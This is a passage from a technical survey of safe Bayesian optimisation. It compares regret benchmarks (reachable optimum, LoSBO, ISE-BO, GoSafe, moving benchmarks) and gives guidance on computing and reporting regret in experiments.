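where d_q is the number of coefficients and λ measures how well the seeds cover them. (It is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the seeds' features, the functions that the coefficients multiply.) Suppose the constraint is a straight line over the inputs 0 to 10, with s = 0.1, a multiplier of 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. If the seeds are 0 and 5, the formula asks for about 1,100 random trials. If they are 2 and 3, it asks for about 27,000, because a small error in the slope between neighbours becomes a large error at input 10.

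More flexible constraints need more seeds. A quadratic in two variables has six coefficients, so it needs six suitably placed seeds. The squared exponential kernel allows infinitely many coefficients, so Amani and colleagues approximate it with a finite number of features, and the number of seeds they need grows roughly as (d + log(T/ε))^d in d dimensions. No fixed, finite seed set is large enough for every T. The theorem for that kernel therefore covers a run of a given length but does not establish that average regret tends to zero with a fixed seed set.

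Losalka and Scarlett explain why the approach fails for Matérn kernels. These kernels allow functions that are exactly zero throughout the seed set and have isolated bumps elsewhere, some safe and some unsafe. An algorithm cannot distinguish the two kinds by measuring within the seed set, however many measurements it takes.

SafeOpt and StageOpt accept any safe seed set, even a single input, but Amani and colleagues point out that both algorithms need a known Lipschitz constant and may never reach x*. In the experiments, SGP-UCB outperformed both only when 21 to 25 of the 100 inputs were seeds. With 11 to 20 seeds, StageOpt did comparatively well, and with at most 10, SGP-UCB performed poorly because its certified set hardly grew. The first phase in these runs ended when the certified set had not grown for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at most, instead of using the theorem's T′.

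### Constraints that are monotone in one variable

Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, see expanding the safe set as the main obstacle to low cumulative regret. Without further structure in the constraint, there is no way to predict which uncertified region contains the best safe input, so they expect that an algorithm has to explore the whole reachable set, including the parts with low values. They argue this informally and do not prove a lower bound.

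The bound for GoOSE does not contradict them, because it measures regret from f*_ε with ε fixed. Regret against f*_0, the optimum for perfect knowledge of the constraint, can be much worse. If q(4) is 1.001 instead of 0.999 in the example with f(4) = 0.3, a search with perfect knowledge could certify the step to input 5, so f*_0 is 3.4. A search with noisy measurements needs about 90,000 trials at input 4 to establish that q(4) is above 1. Until then it has to avoid input 5, because with q(4) = 0.999 the Lipschitz condition would allow input 5 to be unsafe. It loses at least 1.9 per trial during this period, which grows without limit as q(4) gets closer to 1. At ε = 0.1 the region ends at input 4 in both cases, so ε-safe regret does not include this loss.

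Losalka and Scarlett avoid the problem by assuming that inputs become less safe as one variable increases. Each input is a pair (v, x), where v might be the dose of one drug and x the doses of the others. Toxicity rises with v and must not exceed h, and v = 0 is safe for every x. Every x therefore has a known safe starting point, and no unsafe region can cut off part of the domain. This lets them measure regret against the best safe input in the whole domain, not just in a reachable region.

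Their 2022 paper treats the simpler case in which a single function f serves as both objective and constraint, so that the best safe value is h itself. This suits some cancer drugs, whose benefit and toxicity both increase with the dose. For each x, their algorithm M-SafeUCB finds the largest v whose upper confidence bound is still h, or takes v = 0 if the bound is above h everywhere. Among these inputs it tries the most uncertain. The upper bound at the input tried is at least h, so

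h − f(v_t, x_t) ≤ 2 β_t σ_{t−1}(v_t, x_t),

and the cumulative regret is of order β_T √(T γ_T), with no factor for the number of inputs. Expansion costs little here because, unlike in the original SafeOpt setting, the inputs on the boundary have the highest safe values.

When the objective and the constraint differ, inputs on the boundary may again have low values. The 2024 algorithm, M-SafeOpt, handles this by working out how much there is to gain beyond the boundary. It needs two further constants: K_f, the fastest rate at which the objective can rise with v, and K_q, the slowest rate at which toxicity can rise with v.

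Suppose that for some x the toxicity interval at the current boundary is 0.2 wide, with its upper end at h. If K_q = 1, the true boundary is at most 0.2 further along in v. If K_f = 2, the objective can rise by at most 0.4 over that distance. If the objective's upper bound at the current boundary is 1.0, its value at any safe dose beyond the boundary is at most 1.4. If another input already has a lower bound of 1.5, there is no reason to expand at this x. If no certified dose for this x could exceed 1.5 either, M-SafeOpt discards the x.

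M-SafeOpt then tries the most uncertain input among the remaining boundary inputs and the most promising certified dose for each x. An x that has survived both checks can still have a low value, but only if the uncertainty is large. The gap of each trial is at most

(8 + 6K_f/K_q) · max{β_t^q σ_{t−1}^q, β_t^f σ_{t−1}^f},

with both standard deviations taken at the input tried. Costly trials are thus informative ones, as in GP-UCB, and the cumulative regret is of order

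(1 + K_f/K_q) (β_T^q √(T γ_T^q) + β_T^f √(T γ_T^f)).

The ratio K_f/K_q is large when the objective rises steeply with the dose and toxicity rises slowly. Some such limits seem unavoidable. If toxicity is almost flat just below h, locating the dose at which it crosses h takes an enormous number of measurements, and a small error in that dose can mean a large loss in the objective. This is another form of the bottleneck at input 4.

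With the usual choice of β, both papers' bounds share the GP-UCB bound's weakness for rough kernels, though the 2024 paper notes that newer confidence bounds remove this weakness. The better rate of √(T γ_T) is hard to carry over to safe search, because the algorithms Losalka and Scarlett (2022) discuss that achieve it choose their trials in a few large batches. A safe search that worked this way could expand its certified set only between batches, which may not be often enough to reach the boundary.

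In a simulated trial of two drugs, where the benefit peaked at an intermediate dose, M-SafeOpt's average regret fell steadily over the run, while a version of SafeOpt kept trying poor doses near the boundary. But the two performed about equally on a pendulum-control task. Losalka and Scarlett computed K_f and K_q from the true functions, which a doctor could not do. When they made both constants more cautious, by a factor of 2 or 5, regret fell more slowly. Making them too optimistic sped up the search in their tests, but on another problem it could lead M-SafeOpt to discard the region that contains the best dose.

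## Benchmarks for unknown Lipschitz constants and separated safe regions

The reachable optimum depends on the Lipschitz constant L, and the confidence bounds depend on the bound B on the function's norm. An engineer tuning a drone rarely knows either. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tight bound on the norm as notoriously difficult to obtain, and L as easier to interpret but typically just as unknown.

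### When the bounds are guesses

Experimenters often replace the theoretical β_t with a constant multiplier, which can be too small. The formula for β_t adds a positive term to B, so a constant of 2 is too small if B is above 2.

For example, with a squared exponential kernel of variance 1 and a single noise-free measurement of the constraint, q = 1, the mean at an input 0.46 of a lengthscale away is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.44. With a multiplier of 2, the lower bound is 0.03, so the algorithm may try that input. But if the function's norm is 5, the true value there can be as low as −1.2, which is unsafe. Here, a multiplier of 2 gives valid bounds only for norms up to √5 (about 2.24).

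Fiedler and colleagues proposed two remedies in 2024. Real-β-SafeOpt, described earlier, still needs a correct B. LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation) needs only L and a known limit E on the size of the noise. After a reading y at input z, it certifies every x with

y − E − L·d(z, x) ≥ 0.

The GP only helps to choose among certified inputs, so a bad kernel can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

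As shown earlier, a method of this kind is guaranteed to reach only the Lipschitz region for ε = 2E. In the eleven-point example, the benchmark falls from 3.4 for E = 0.1 to 2.0 for E = 0.15, because the lowest possible reading at input 4 no longer certifies input 5. With E = 0.15, the search can still certify input 5 if it gets a reading of at least 1.15 at input 4, where q is 1.2. If the noise is uniform, this happens with probability 2/3.

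LoSBO still needs L, and so does scoring a search against f*_ε, even if the search itself never uses L. In the earlier example, too large an L lowered the benchmark to 2.0, and too small an L raised it to 5.5. A search that settles at input 7 has a regret of −1.4 per trial against the lower value, which makes it look better than it is, and appears to have a regret of 2.1 per trial indefinitely against the higher one. The true constant on this grid is 0.95, but L = 0.8 happens to give the correct region too, so a plausible benchmark is not evidence that L is right.

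### Letting the GP define the region

Bottero and colleagues remove L from the benchmark. They ask which inputs every reasonable GP would certify once it has learned the constraint on the current set S. Their one-step operator is

R_ε(S) = {x in D : every GP in 𝒢_ε(S) certifies x}.

The collection 𝒢_ε(S) contains each GP, conditioned on some data set, that meets two conditions:

- its bounds μ ± βσ contain the true constraint at every input, after each measurement in the data set;
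- after the last measurement, βσ is at most ε at every input in S.

A point x is certified if the GP's lower bound at x is at least zero, or was at an earlier stage. Applying the operator repeatedly, starting from the seed, gives the reachable region, as before.

The multiplier β now affects the benchmark as well as the search. For example, suppose a GP has data only at the seed, where its mean is 0.9 and βσ is 0.1. With the kernel from the last example and β = 2, it certifies inputs up to 0.43 of a lengthscale away. With β = 4, it certifies inputs only up to 0.22 of a lengthscale away, although its confidence bounds at the seed are the same. Since every GP in the collection must certify an input, one GP with conservative bounds is enough to exclude it.

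This causes trouble when β_t comes from the theoretical formula, because β_t grows without limit as measurements accumulate and the definition does not limit the size of the data sets or where the measurements lie. For example, the collection includes a GP with an extremely large number of accurate measurements at an unsafe input, followed by enough at the seed to bring βσ there below ε. Its multiplier is so large that it can certify only the seed. On a finite domain that contains an unsafe input, with a squared exponential kernel, the region therefore shrinks to the seed. A constant multiplier avoids this, but brings back the problem of guessed bounds. Limiting the size of the data sets would be a better fix.

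The algorithm, ISE-BO (information-theoretic safe exploration and optimisation), does not need to compute this region. For an input z, the GP gives a probability p that z is unsafe. The uncertainty about its safety is the entropy

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is largest when p is one half. For each certified x, ISE-BO estimates how much a measurement there would reduce this entropy at the z it would tell most about. It also estimates how much the measurement would reveal about the best value in the certified set. It then tries the input for which the larger of these two gains is highest.

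This rule can run trials at a bottleneck even if the objective there is poor, because it scores information about safety separately from the objective. It also accounts for noise that varies between inputs. SafeOpt's rule uses only the width of the bounds, so it may keep measuring where the readings are too noisy to help.

On a finite domain, Bottero and colleagues prove that the certified set eventually contains the whole region. For a simplified version of the rule, they also prove that the standard deviation at the reachable optimum x* falls to any chosen level. A regret bound then follows by the same argument as for SafeOpt. If the algorithm recommends the certified input with the highest lower bound, the ε-safe regret of the recommendation is at most 2β_tσ_t(x*).

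### Requiring slack at the new input

*Transductive Active Learning* starts from a different quantity, the uncertainty that would remain at x if one knew the constraint perfectly at every input in S. Its square is the conditional variance

η_S²(x) = Var[q(x) | q(z) for all z in S].

This is zero inside S and usually positive outside. The operator adds an input if its true constraint value exceeds a multiple of the remaining uncertainty:

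R_{ε,β}(S) = S ∪ {x outside S : q(x) − β(η_S(x) + ε) ≥ 0}.

With several constraints, x has to pass the test for each. As S grows, η_S(x) falls, so an input that fails at one step may pass later.

The Lipschitz operator tests whether some known input has enough slack to certify x, whereas this one tests whether x itself has enough slack. Suppose that S contains one input, β is 2 and ε is 0.1. With the same kernel, an input 0.2 of a lengthscale away needs a constraint value of about 0.60, and an input half a lengthscale away needs 1.14. Even an input whose value S determines completely needs 0.2, so the benchmark always leaves out inputs very close to the safety limit, unless they are seeds.

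The paper defines the region in its convergence theorem using a β at least as large as every multiplier up to the trial at which the guarantee takes effect. A smaller ε delays that trial and so raises β. The slack βε may fall while βη_S(x) rises, so a smaller ε can shrink the region, which never happens with a fixed Lipschitz constant. If the domain is finite and every outside input keeps some uncertainty, as it does with a squared exponential kernel, the region shrinks to the seeds as ε approaches zero.

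That is a defect of the benchmark, because the algorithm keeps the inputs it certified earlier, when its multiplier was smaller. It also means the region cannot be the largest set any safe algorithm could explore, which is how *Transductive Active Learning* describes it. Another algorithm with tighter valid bounds could certify more inputs.

The proof shows convergence to the full repeated region only when the true safe set is finite. On a continuous domain, it covers the inputs the operator can reach in k steps, for any finite k, and the number of trials grows with k.

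### Measuring distance with the kernel

A third way to avoid specifying L is to keep the Lipschitz argument and let the kernel supply the distance. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* certifies x from z if

q(z) − δ − ‖q‖·d_k(z, x) ≥ 0.

Here d_k is the kernel distance introduced earlier, ‖q‖ is the constraint's norm, and δ is the paper's symbol for the accuracy ε. The user no longer chooses L but has to know the norm. In the earlier example with a squared exponential kernel, z certified inputs up to about half a lengthscale away. If a cautious user doubles the norm, this distance falls to about a quarter of a lengthscale. Overestimating the norm therefore shrinks the benchmark, just as overestimating L does.

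The guarantee, called δ-reachable optimality, is the stronger form of SafeOpt's: even the lower bound at the recommended input is within δ of the reachable optimum. The stopping time t* has to satisfy SafeOpt's condition, with δ in place of ε. The difference lies in β_t. To handle noise with heavy tails, the algorithm draws many samples from a known noise distribution in each round j and takes the largest absolute value as the bound e_j. The multiplier is then

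β_t = ‖q‖ + (√λ_t / s) √(e_1² + … + e_t²),

where λ_t is slightly below 1 and s² is the constant that the GP adds to the diagonal of its covariance matrix.

The paper needs β_t to grow no faster than √t, but its only evidence for this is one simulated robot-arm experiment. Even growth at that rate would be too fast. If the noise bounds are all approximately E, the second term of β_t is about E√t/s. Then β_t²/t stays above a positive constant while γ_t keeps growing, so for a small enough δ no t* satisfies the condition.

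This is because averaging barely tightens these bounds. After t measurements at one input, the standard deviation is about s/√t, but β_tσ_t is still at least about E. In the robot-arm experiment, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01. The paper's rule requires 94 noise samples in the first round, the largest of which is typically about 0.027. Each confidence interval is then at least 0.05 wide, whereas δ was 0.001. Intersecting the intervals from different rounds can narrow them further, but the proof does not use this. The reachable optimum is still well defined in this experiment, but the theorem does not bound the time the search takes to find it.

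Tokmak and colleagues do not use the norm. They assume that the unknown function is a random combination of chosen basis functions and that they can sample other functions from the same distribution. In each round they generate many functions consistent with the data so far and take the highest and lowest values at each input as the bounds. On a domain of 1,000 inputs, the standard theory requires 21,338 sampled functions. With a method that counts how many of the samples determine the bounds, they needed 674 in the final batch and 1,877 in total.

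The theorem covers only safety. In any given round, with confidence at least 1 − κ, the chosen input satisfies the constraints with probability at least 1 − ν. The theorem does not define a reachable region or guarantee that the recommended input is close to any optimum, so it offers no replacement for f*_ε. The safety guarantee is also per round. With ν = 0.1, as in the experiments, the permitted failure probabilities add up to 2 over 20 rounds, and a sum above 1 gives no useful bound on the probability of a violation during the run. Still, the method tuned a real pendulum for 20 rounds without a violation.

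### Crossing a gap with a backup controller

None of these regions provides a way to reach input 10, which is safe and has a value of 5.0 but lies beyond the unsafe input 9. On a robot, an engineer can stop a trial before it does harm, an option that the eleven-point example leaves out. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this option to search for safe settings that are not connected to the seed set.

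GoSafe applies to a robot whose state, such as its joint angles and speeds, changes during a trial. A trial is safe if the state satisfies the constraints throughout. GoSafe learns which pairs of controller setting and starting state are safe, in three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt over the settings, always from the normal starting state.
2. It varies the starting state as well, to learn from which states a known setting can keep the robot safe.
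3. It tries settings that it has not certified, but only from states where a backup setting is known to work. If the state reaches the border of the learned safe region, GoSafe switches to the backup.

If a trial finishes without a switch, GoSafe adds its setting to the certified set, even if that setting is far from all the others. GoSafe then returns to the first two stages and explores around that setting. If a trial ends early, GoSafe may repeat it once the safe region has grown, because the setting may have been safe.

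The reachable region grows in the same two ways. Each step adds every pair that Lipschitz inference can certify at accuracy ε, and any pair whose starting state has a backup and whose trajectory never touches the border of the region obtained by Lipschitz inference. With probability at least 1 − δ, GoSafe converges to within ε of the best setting in the region obtained by repeating this step, but the theorem does not specify how many trials this takes.

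That benchmark equals the best value among all safe settings if the trajectory of the best one, starting from the normal state, never touches the border of the region GoSafe can learn. If the best controller needs a brief swing through states from which no backup is known to recover, GoSafe will interrupt it every time. The proof also assumes:

- at least one safe seed, with some slack to allow for rounding the state to a grid;
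- known Lipschitz constants for changes in both the setting and the starting state;
- valid confidence bounds, and therefore a known bound on the norm;
- continuous monitoring of the state, with a backup that can take over at any moment.

Suppose the inputs in the eleven-point example are controller settings that meet these conditions, and that a trial at input 10 stays within the recoverable states. The benchmark then rises from 3.4 to 5.0. GoSafe may also try input 9, but the backup takes over before the violation. The robot never completes that trial, so it should not be credited with f(9) = 5.5. Baumann and colleagues assign interrupted trials a reward of zero, so this one would have a regret of 5.0. The choice of reward matters if finding a new region takes many interruptions.

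GoSafe was tested on a Furuta pendulum, which balances a pole on a rotating arm. After 20 trials in the first stage and 100 in the second, the global search found a separate safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. In two runs, a constrained method that permits violations found a similar controller after 28 and 18 trials, with 10 and 7 failures. The GoSafe experiment used a constant multiplier and sampled the state 50 times a second, so the proof does not strictly cover it.

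A backup does not help when the harm is immediate. A patient given a painful stimulus feels the pain before anyone can switch off the stimulus, so the relevant region for such trials is still the one connected to the seeds.

### A benchmark that moves with the search

One can avoid specifying any reachable region by comparing each trial with the best input certified so far. Liu and colleagues do this in the theory for their fuselage method. If Ŝ_t is the certified set in round t, and N_t the number of measurement queries in that round, their regret is

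sum over t of N_t [max over x in Ŝ_t of f(x) − f(x_t)].

They prove upper bounds on this sum without having to show that the certified set grows, because inputs outside it do not count. Their selection rule does favour inputs near the estimated safety boundary, but the weight on this preference falls from one half in the first round to 1 per cent in the ninety-ninth.

Such a benchmark can be zero even when the search is stuck. In the version of the eleven-point example where f(4) is 0.3, suppose that one measurement at an input certifies its neighbours up to the distances for ε = 0.1. One search tries inputs 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Another tries input 2 once and input 3 five times, because its selection rule ranks input 4 below input 3.

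| | Inputs tried | Regret against the certified set | ε-safe regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding search | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Stuck search | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 11.9 |

The stuck search is always at the best input it has certified, so its regret against the moving benchmark is zero. The expanding search incurs a regret of 1.2 by measuring input 4 when input 3, with a value of 1.5, was available. The stuck search therefore does better against the moving benchmark, but the expanding search does better against the fixed benchmark of 3.4, where each further trial at input 3 adds 1.9 to the stuck search's regret.

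Liu and colleagues acknowledge that regret within the current safe set omits part of the regret against a fixed safe optimum. They call the omitted part the "safe-set gap", the difference between the fixed optimum and the best value in the set. Their theorems bound only the regret within the set. Their experiments use fixed comparison points, such as the perfect fit described earlier, so the reported regret includes the loss from failing to expand the set. This makes it a more demanding measure than the one in the theorems. Regret within the set can still help with diagnosis. If it is low while ε-safe regret stays high, the search is optimising well within a set that is too small.

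### The benchmarks side by side

In each row, the benchmark is the highest value of the objective in the region described. The assumptions are needed either to define that region or to guarantee that a search can compete with the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Region | Main assumptions | Dependence on the seed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | The whole domain | None about safety | None |
| SGP-UCB's benchmark | All inputs with q(x) ≥ ε | Seeds that reveal the constraint everywhere | None for the benchmark, but the guarantee needs suitable seeds |
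| Reachable optimum f*_ε | Inputs certified step by step from the seeds by Lipschitz inference | Known L, valid confidence bounds | Strong; more seeds can only enlarge the region |
| LoSBO | The same region with ε = 2E | Known L and noise limit E | Strong |
| Bottero and colleagues | Inputs that every GP with valid, sufficiently narrow bounds certifies | Suitable kernel, known norm bound, limited multiplier | Strong |
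| *Transductive Active Learning* | Inputs with slack of at least β(η_S(x) + ε), added step by step | Suitable kernel, known norm bound | Strong |
| *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* | Lipschitz region with kernel distance and the norm in place of L | Known norm, noise that one can sample | Strong |
| GoSafe | Lipschitz region plus settings whose trajectories stay where a backup works | Known Lipschitz constants and norm bound, state monitoring, backup control | Weaker; the region can include separate safe areas |
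| Liu and colleagues, theory | Inputs certified in the current round | Valid confidence bounds | Depends on the seeds and on the search's own trials |

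## Computing and reporting the metric in experiments

Calculating ε-safe regret requires the true values of the objective and the constraint at every input, including the unsafe ones. Researchers can get these values for functions they generate themselves and for simulators, where a crash does no harm. In experiments on patients or real robots, they have to report a different measure.

### The calculation for a known function

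1. Choose a finite grid and record the true, noise-free values of f and q at every input.
2. Fix ε, the seed set and the distance measure d. Set L to the largest value of |q(x) − q(x′)| / d(x, x′) over all pairs of inputs.
3. Start with the seed set as the region. Take an input z from the region and add every x with q(z) − ε − L·d(z, x) ≥ 0. Continue until every input in the region has had its turn as z.
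4. Take the largest true value of f in the region. This is f*_ε.
5. Run the algorithm on noisy measurements and record the inputs it tries.
6. Subtract the true value f(x_t) from f*_ε for each trial, and combine the gaps into simple, cumulative or average regret.
7. Repeat with other functions and seeds, recomputing f*_ε each time, and average the results.

Step 3 is quick because the true q never changes, so each input has to be processed only once. A 50 × 50 grid requires at most 2,500², or 6.25 million, comparisons. With several constraints, an input joins the region once it has passed the test for every constraint, possibly with a different z for each.

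Step 6 uses true values because noisy readings distort simple regret. Suppose a search evaluates the reachable optimum 100 times and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest reading will be about 0.25 above the true value on average, so the simple regret would be about −0.25 instead of 0. Such errors largely cancel out in the average regret.

The choice of seeds can hide differences between algorithms. Ten inputs in the eleven-point example are safe, but three of them (0, 8 and 10) are too close to the safety limit to certify a neighbour. A search that starts at one of these and relies on Lipschitz inference can only repeat its seed. The seed is then the reachable optimum, so the regret is zero from the first trial. With seeds drawn at random from the safe inputs, about 30 per cent of each such algorithm's runs would be stuck at the seed. In their 2018 simulations, Sui and colleagues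 reduced this risk by accepting only seeds that exceeded the safety threshold by more than half a standard deviation of the safety function.

Step 2 gives the smallest L that is valid on the grid. The benchmark should use this L even when the algorithm is given a larger one, as a cautious engineer might do. Otherwise the larger L would lower the benchmark along with the algorithm's performance, and the regret would not reflect the performance lost to caution.

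To make the result reproducible, a paper has to state:

- the grid, and either the test functions or the kernel, hyperparameters and random seeds that generated them;
- whether the objective and the constraint are the same function, and the safety threshold;
- the values of ε and L, the distance measure, and whether ε is the full width of the confidence interval or half of it;
- how the experimenters chose the seed sets;
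- the noise level, the confidence multiplier, and whether the algorithm certifies inputs by L or by GP bounds;
- the form of regret, the trials that count towards it, and any normalisation;
- the number of functions, seeds and trials, and the spread of the results;
- the number of violations of the true constraint.

It also matters whether the algorithm re-estimates its hyperparameters during the run. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* lists many safe optimisation papers that kept them fixed.

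### Three experiments with a reachable benchmark

| | SafeOpt (2015) | GoOSE (2019) | ISE-BO (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test functions | 100 | 40 in one dimension, 10 in two | 50 |
| Domain | [0, 1]², 50 × 50 grid | [−1, 1], 200 points; [0, 1]², 25 × 25 grid | [−1, 1]² |
| Objective and constraint | Same function | Same function | Same function in one test, independent in another |
| Regret | Simple | Average, normalised | Simple |
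| Benchmark | f*_0 | f*_ε | f*_ε |

For each function in the 2015 experiment, Sui and colleagues ran each algorithm from 100 random safe seeds, with 100 rounds per run. They estimated L from the gradients of several other functions drawn from the same GP. If a test function was steeper than this estimate, its benchmark region could have included unsafe inputs.

SafeOpt had lower average regret than GP-UCB confined to certified inputs, and the average regret of unrestricted GP-UCB fell below zero. The averaged curves do not show how often the confined GP-UCB got stuck. An average regret of 0.2 could mean a regret of 0.2 in every run, or a regret of 2 in one run out of ten and none in the other nine.

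Regret was less informative in a second test, on film ratings. Ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5, so every algorithm soon found a film with the top reachable rating, and regret fell to zero. Sui and colleagues therefore reported how much of the reachable set each algorithm explored in 300 rounds, with and without stopping at the first violation. Without stopping, GP-UCB explored nearly all of the set but recommended many films the user disliked. For one user, who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating, GP-UCB's fourth recommendation was below the safety threshold. Sui and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on 126 electrode configurations tested on rats with spinal cord injuries.

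Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt in 2019. They drew functions from a GP with variance 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Their plots count safety tests as trials, including those GoOSE runs. GoOSE's average ε-safe regret fell faster than that of the other two, especially in two dimensions, where the safe region has more boundary points that are irrelevant to finding the optimum. The two-dimensional result comes from only ten functions.

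The algorithms in this experiment used GP bounds to certify inputs as safe, but the benchmark depends on L, and the main text gives no value for L or ε. The missing values do not affect the ranking of the algorithms on a given function, but they make a curve's distance from zero harder to interpret.

They also plotted normalised regret without saying in the main text what they divided by. In the eleven-point example, the careful search has an average regret of 1.15. Dividing by the gap at its first trial gives 0.48, while dividing by the largest gap in the reachable region gives 0.36. Normalisation can also reverse the ranking of two algorithms. Suppose values vary by 10 on one function and by 1 on another. Algorithm A has a regret of 1 on the first function and 0.8 on the second, and algorithm B has 3 and 0.1. Without normalisation, A has the lower mean (0.9 against 1.55). After dividing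 by the range of each function, B has the lower mean (0.2 against 0.45).

Using one function for both the objective and the constraint, as in the 2015 and 2019 experiments, can also change how algorithms compare. Bottero and colleagues tested this with max-value entropy search (MES), which picks the input that would reveal most about the highest value of the objective. They ran it for 100 rounds per function, once without restrictions and once confined to inputs certified as safe. The confined version did about as well as SafeOpt and their own algorithm, ISE-BO, when a single function was used, but very badly when the objective and constraint were independent functions, where SafeOpt and ISE-BO still did well.

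Their explanation is that, with a single function, the edge of the certified set is often also a promising place to look for the optimum, so the confined search expands the set as a side effect. Experiments with a single function may therefore make methods that neglect expansion look better than they are.

Bottero and colleagues also report violations, with these figures in a row labelled "% Safety violations":

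| ISE-BO | MES, confined | MES, unrestricted | SafeOpt, L = 0.01 | SafeOpt, L = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 ± 0.002 | 0.004 ± 0.007 | 0.379 ± 0.239 | 0.001 ± 0.001 | 0.001 ± 0.001 |

These figures must be fractions rather than percentages, because a single violation in 5,000 trials (50 runs of 100) would already be 0.02 per cent. The unrestricted search therefore broke the constraint in about 38 per cent of its trials, and ISE-BO in about 0.1 per cent, or about five trials in total. These violations could affect up to a tenth of the ISE-BO runs.

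Another test used a simulated pendulum, where the best safe setting was also the best overall. The unrestricted search therefore quickly reached zero regret and could not go below it. Such problems help measure how much caution slows a method, but they do not test whether the benchmark is fair when the best input is out of reach.

### What to report when the truth is unknown

The simplest substitute for regret is the best value found so far. Sui and colleagues used it in their 2018 simulations, along with the number of certified inputs, although they knew the true functions. They compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on 30 combinations of objective and safety functions, with ten seeds for each, and StageOpt did at least as well on both measures. For a given problem and seed, the best value ranks methods in the same order as simple regret, but it doesn't show how far either method is from the reachable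 optimum. In the test with one safety function, the plotted values lie between about 2.05 and 2.15. The better method would be close to a reachable optimum of 2.16, but both methods would be far from an optimum of 3.

In their clinical trial, Sui and colleagues used the physician's best choice of stimulation pattern as the benchmark. A smoothed curve of StageOpt's results rose above this benchmark after about 400 of the 564 trials, and none of the patterns tried was unsafe. If the physician's pattern is in the reachable region, the reachable optimum is at least as good, so any single trial's shortfall from the physician's pattern is a lower bound on its ε-safe regret.

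The trial is weaker evidence that StageOpt caused the improvement. It involved only one patient, and Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the patient's response does not improve over time. If practice or recovery improved the patient's grip, the curve would have risen even with a fixed pattern, while the physician's benchmark stayed the same. Repeating the physician's pattern at intervals would have helped to separate the effect of practice or recovery from that of StageOpt.

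In their 2025 tests on a real robot arm, Baumann and colleagues tuned three stiffness settings, starting from the manufacturer's values. After every five experiments, they ran an extra one with the settings the algorithm currently estimated to be best, and reported the reward from that run. This avoids selecting a lucky reading from an earlier trial, and it tests the settings an engineer would use. By this measure, their method improved faster than SafeOpt. The extra runs add 20 per cent to the number of experiments and should count towards the total when experiments are expensive or risky.

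### Stopping when a bound on regret is small enough

Confidence bounds can give an upper limit on regret when the true optimum is unknown. *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (Wilson, 2024) proposes ending a search once it has found an input that is close enough to the optimum with high probability under the model. The method estimates this probability from random samples of the GP.

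Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, instead use the bound from the analysis of GP-UCB:

f* − f(x_t) ≤ 2 β_t σ_{t−1}(x_t) + 1/t².

The last term accounts for the continuous domain, which the proof approximates by an increasingly fine grid. Every term on the right-hand side is known, so the search can stop once it falls below a tolerance ζ.

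The regret bound can then be tightened because past data determine x_t, so the lower confidence bound needs to hold only at that input. The upper bound must still hold across the whole grid because the optimum's location is unknown. In a four-dimensional example at round 20, this reduces one of the two multipliers from 10.2 to 3.7. With a standard deviation of 0.01 at x_t, the regret bound falls from 0.203 to 0.138.

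In their experiments, with 50 runs per problem, the results depended heavily on the model. Their stopping rule and Wilson's both had a target success rate of 95 per cent. On two-dimensional functions drawn from a GP with known hyperparameters and low noise, their rule stopped after 77 trials on average. The regret was within the tolerance of 0.1 in every run, but the search had already reached that level after about six trials. Wilson's rule stopped after 6.4 trials on average and succeeded in 98 per cent of runs. In six dimensions, with hyperparameters estimated during the run, their rule succeeded in only 72 per cent of runs at the lower noise level, and Wilson's in 20 per cent.

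Wang and colleagues measure regret from the best value in the whole domain, with no safety constraint. Applying their rule only to the certified set would bound regret within that set, and this bound can be far below the ε-safe regret. In the earlier example with f(4) = 0.3, the certified inputs are 0 to 4, and the highest upper bound on the objective is 1.65, at input 3. The lower bound there is 1.35, so the rule would give input 3 a regret of at most 0.30. Its ε-safe regret is 1.9, because the reachable optimum is at input 7, which the search has not yet certified.

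The upper bound therefore has to cover every input that might still turn out to be reachable. GoOSE's optimistic set O_t does this if every seed has a slack of at least ε. For the recommended input x̂_t, this gives

f*_ε − f(x̂_t) ≤ [max over O_t of u_t^f(x)] − l_t^f(x̂_t).

In the example, O_t includes input 5, because the constraint at input 4 could be as high as 1.5. If the objective's upper bound at input 5 is 4, the limit on regret is at least 4 − 1.35 = 2.65, so the search continues. It can stop once it has ruled out such inputs or shown that they are not much better than the recommended one.

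On a finite grid, if GP-UCB chooses an already certified point from O_t, the simpler bound 2β_tσ_{t−1}(x_t) also applies to the ε-safe regret of that trial. On a continuous domain, the proof would need another step because the grid point nearest to the reachable optimum might not be in O_t.

A rule based on O_t can stop a search earlier than SafeOpt's stopping rule, which *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* also uses. Under SafeOpt's rule, a search may evaluate an expander that could certify only low-value inputs as safe. With O_t, the search can skip such an expander once the upper bounds on those inputs' values are low enough.

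Experimenters could use the same idea to report a figure for a real system. After T trials, they can take the highest upper bound on the objective in O_T, subtract from it the lower bound at each input tried, and add up the differences. The total is an upper limit on cumulative ε-safe regret if L is correct and the confidence bounds on both functions hold. These conditions are demanding, and the warning in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* about bounds based on an assumed norm applies here too.

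### How recent experiments report performance

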